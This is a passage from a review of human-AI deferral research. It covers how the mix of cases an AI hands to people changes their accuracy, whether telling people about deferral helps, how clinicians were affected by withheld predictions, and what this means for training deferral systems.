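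The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to a balanced set (75 images of each class), a mostly smooth set (135 smooth and 15 non-smooth) or the reverse. All the sets came from the same pools of images, so harder images are unlikely to explain differences between the groups. The table shows the share of correct answers. The 78% and the 65% on non-smooth galaxies are calculated from the paper's other averages.

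| Set | Volunteers | Smooth galaxies | Non-smooth galaxies | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 73 | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 72 | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 81 | 79% | 65% | 66% |

Volunteers did worst on whichever class was most common in their set. The set's effect on accuracy depended strongly on the class of the image (χ² = 278.95 with 2 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). After adjustment for differences between volunteers and between images, the odds of classifying a smooth galaxy correctly were 2.19 times as high in the balanced set as in the mostly smooth one, and the odds for a non-smooth galaxy were 1.89 times as high in the balanced set as in the mostly non-smooth one.

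The set had no significant effect on accuracy overall (p = 0.735), although the last column shows a drop of about ten points. The test gives the two classes equal weight, so the gain on the rare class offsets the loss on the common one. In the cases a deferral system actually sends, the common class counts nine times as much as the rare one toward accuracy.

Volunteers seem to have expected a fairly even mix of smooth and non-smooth images. The accuracies imply that they called only about 57% of the images in the mostly smooth set smooth, when 90% were. Answering "smooth" every time would have scored 90%, compared with the volunteers' average of 65%.

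### Why the common class suffers

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This effect would have made volunteers do worst on the rare class, but they did best on it.

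Pesenti and colleagues therefore favour the test-taker's effect. A student who has answered "B" four times in a row may doubt a fifth "B", because people expect the right answers on a test to vary. To look for this effect, they examined the trials on which volunteers changed their answer from the previous one. In the lopsided sets, a change was less likely to be correct the longer the run of identical answers before it. The log-odds that a change was correct fell by 0.08 per answer in the run in the mostly smooth set and by 0.05 in the mostly non-smooth set, but did not fall in the balanced set.

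The researchers call this analysis exploratory and its result inconclusive. The experiment manipulated the mix of images but not the length of the runs, which depended on the volunteers' answers.

There is also a statistical problem, because the decline would appear even in someone with no such habit. A hypothetical volunteer who judged each image in the mostly smooth set on its own, with the accuracies in the table, would say "smooth" more often than "non-smooth", so long runs would usually be runs of "smooth". An answer of "non-smooth", which ends such a run, is right only 20% of the time because so few images are non-smooth. An answer of "smooth", which ends a run of "non-smooth", is right 98% of the time. The volunteer's changes of answer would therefore be right 64% of the time after a single answer and 43% after five identical ones. In the balanced set, accuracy would hardly depend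 on the length of the run.

The streak analysis thus adds little to the main result, which other explanations also fit. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes one of them, prevalence-induced concept change, in which people stretch a category to include borderline cases when it becomes rare. For example, people sorting coloured dots began to call purple dots blue once blue dots became rare. Volunteers who stretched "non-smooth" in this way would make their extra mistakes on smooth galaxies, which is where the extra mistakes occurred.

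The direction of the bias seems to depend on feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, low prevalence made participants reluctant to report the target if they received feedback. Without feedback, this effect disappeared and the data leaned slightly the other way. Pesenti and colleagues gave no feedback, so their result is as expected from this study. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, because accuracy stayed flat across the three blocks of 50 images.

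### Telling people that the system deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, kept the mix of cases fixed and varied what people knew about the system. Their 198 online volunteers judged whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The system deferred about 1% of the photographs. The model was right on 57.7% of these, compared with 97.8% of the rest.

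Each volunteer judged 80 deferred photographs, 20 in each of four conditions. Volunteers were right 58.4% of the time with no message, 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred, about 56% when shown only the model's prediction, and about 59% when given both. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who know the model deferred expect a hard image and concentrate more, but they did not measure this.

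Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy because wrong predictions hurt more than right ones helped. Compared with no message, a prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had misclassified. Even without seeing the prediction, people tended to agree with the model when it was right, so showing it could help only a little.

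The size of this harm depends on which photographs the study used. The researchers chose them so that the model was right on exactly half. The model was right on 57.7% of all deferred photographs, and with that mix the same effects would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8.

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found no benefit from telling people that an AI had deferred cases to them. They trained a confidence comparison system on ImageNet-16H, using one recorded human answer per photograph, and had 196 online volunteers classify 20 photographs each. One group knew that an AI had deferred the photographs to them, another received deferred photographs without being told, and the third received photographs drawn at random from the whole test set.

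| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred photographs, informed | 84.51% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Deferred photographs, not informed | 83.73% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random photographs | 67.13% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

The two deferral groups did not differ significantly on any measure. This only weakly contradicts Bondi and colleagues. If the groups were of about equal size, the 95% interval for the effect of being informed runs from roughly −3 to +5 points, which includes the 3.5-point gain in the Serengeti experiment. The Serengeti photographs were also much harder for people, which left more room for extra effort to help.

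Hemmer and colleagues conclude that delegation by an AI improves people's performance and satisfaction. However, the random group saw different photographs, so the 17-point gain doesn't show that anyone became better at the same task. Hemmer and colleagues also argue that people improved partly because they felt more confident in their own ability. But they measured confidence after the task, so people may have felt more capable because the photographs suited them.

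The experiment is better evidence that a system can predict human error. People were right on about 84% of the photographs the system deferred to them, compared with 60% for the classifier on the same photographs. The system had learned from other people's recorded answers, and its predictions held for new people. Accuracy on all the photographs was 80.01%, compared with 75.83% for the classifier alone. These figures imply that the system deferred about 17% of the test set, or some 40 photographs.

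### Clinicians and an AI that abstains

In the experiment with clinicians, the message about deferral did harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, who decided online how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The usual causes of this condition are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each has its own treatment, and a patient can have several at once. A model gave a separate prediction for each cause.

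Each clinician first treated three patients without the model. For the next six patients, the researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see either all the model's predictions or the notice "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. They used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and also withheld a few correct ones because no real system would be perfect. The table covers only the conditions where the system withheld its prediction or would have withheld it.

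| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its usual level but left missed treatment 11 points higher than with no AI. Between the first and last columns, the difference in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy was not. Before starting, clinicians had to confirm they understood that the model might defer whether or not it had predicted the condition. The researchers suspect that some still read a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the predictions still on the screen made the other causes come to mind more easily.

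Participants always judged the unaided cases first, so the comparison with no AI may also reflect practice or tiredness. The design also differs from ordinary deferral, because the model abstained on one condition while giving its opinion on others for the same patient. The Serengeti task had one question per image, so a deferral notice could only mean that the image was difficult.

### Help with the hardest cases

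In *Learning To Guide Human Decision Makers With Vision-Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024) object to deferral because it leaves the expert without help on the cases the model abstains on, which are typically the hardest, and because people may stop checking the machine on the other cases. They propose that the person make every decision, with written guidance from the machine, such as a description of what an X-ray shows.

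One study trained a report-writing model to produce text that leads to correct diagnoses, with another neural network in place of the human reader. With its reports, the F1 score over 14 findings was 27.35, compared with 26.19 for the same model without the special training. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) uses conformal methods to structure such guidance and also reports improved decisions in a simulated scenario.

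The human experiments are a reason to be careful with this remedy. Clinicians were 12 points less accurate when they saw wrong predictions, and a deferral system defers the cases on which its predictions are often wrong. A description of the image might mislead people less than a diagnosis, because they draw the conclusion themselves. But a description that omits a faint shadow could have the same effect as a wrong prediction, and a simulated reader can't show how a radiologist would react.

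### What this means for training

Deferral systems usually learn from answers that people gave before any deferral took place. ImageNet-16H, for example, has equal numbers of photographs in each class. If the system then sends people more photographs from some classes than from others, its estimates of human error can be wrong as soon as it is deployed.

Suppose a developer collects volunteers' answers on a balanced set of galaxies and finds that they classify 72% of the smooth ones correctly. The classifier is right on only 68% of one group of smooth galaxies, so the developer has the system defer that group, expecting to gain 4 correct answers per 100. If the deferred set becomes 90% smooth as a result, the volunteers' accuracy on smooth galaxies falls to 62%, and deferral loses 6 correct answers per 100 instead. The predictor of human error was accurate on the data it learned from, but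 the deferral rule changed the mix of galaxies the volunteers saw, so its predictions no longer held.

Retraining on the deferred cases may not fix the problem. The volunteers' accuracy in the new data would be 62%, so the system would stop deferring smooth galaxies. The mix of deferred galaxies would then become more even, the volunteers' accuracy would recover towards 72%, and the new estimate would be wrong as well. Online methods, such as the one by Saketos and colleagues, learn from the cases their own deferrals produce, but theirs treats the accuracy it estimates as fixed. A rule that tracks the expert's recent results, like the recurrent system of Mou and colleagues, could detect the drop if the right answers arrive quickly.

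A more direct solution would be to estimate how the expert's accuracy depends on both the case and the recent mix of cases. The developer would need to collect the expert's answers under several mixes, and the system would have to plan ahead, as it must with an expert who tires. Pesenti and colleagues recommend deferral methods that model this dependence but do not build one.

### Possible remedies

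The simplest remedy that Pesenti and colleagues propose is to tell people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. In the galaxy task, this would probably have moved answers towards the common class and raised overall accuracy. In screening for a rare disease, it could lead people to miss more cases through the prevalence effect.

Another option is to add cases the classifier could have handled, as Nash and colleagues suggest doing with normal X-rays. Balancing a set of 135 smooth and 15 non-smooth galaxies would take 120 more non-smooth ones. Going by the accuracies in the table, this would prevent about 12 errors on the original 150 images, but people would have to judge 80% more images.

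Short training sessions would cost less. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, people became more willing to report targets after a brief block in which targets were common and they received feedback, and the change persisted when targets became rare again. Feedback on ordinary work is harder to provide because, as *When experience does not promote expertise* points out, nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known.

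A hospital could, however, measure its radiologists' accuracy on the deferred list itself by mixing in old cases with known diagnoses. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, used this method in a breast screening service, adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without over nine months.

Letting people choose which cases to hand over seems less promising than letting the AI choose. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues found that people and an AI together outperformed the AI alone when the AI delegated to people, but not when people delegated to the AI.

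### From volunteers to professionals

The prevalence effect also occurs in professionals. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, six radiologists later reviewed all 100 added mammograms in a session where half showed cancer. They missed a much smaller percentage of the cancers than mammographers had missed in the clinic, where cancer was rare. The skin lesion study found no sign that expertise changed the effects, although its measure of expertise was crude.

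The direction of the bias may still differ. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that feedback can determine the direction when people don't already know how common the target is. Radiologists know that most screening films are normal, whereas the galaxy volunteers had no reason to expect a 90% majority. A radiologist given a list with four times the usual share of disease might therefore miss too many cases at first, because they assume disease is as rare as before. After adjusting to the new list, they might miss fewer than before deferral began.

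Clinicians' reactions to a deferral message seem to depend more on their experience with decision support tools than on length of training. Missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 among the 78 who had. But the study was too small to test these differences, and the experienced clinicians were also more likely to be male, older and physicians. In the Serengeti experiment, two conservation experts took the same survey, and both did better when they knew the model had deferred.

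Hemmer and colleagues suggest that experts may want more control than volunteers do, and that people who find meaning in a task may resent a system that takes part of it away. The four deferral experiments took participants between about 10 and 30 minutes, which is too short to show whether such resentment develops or whether clinicians learn the new mix of cases after months of working with it.
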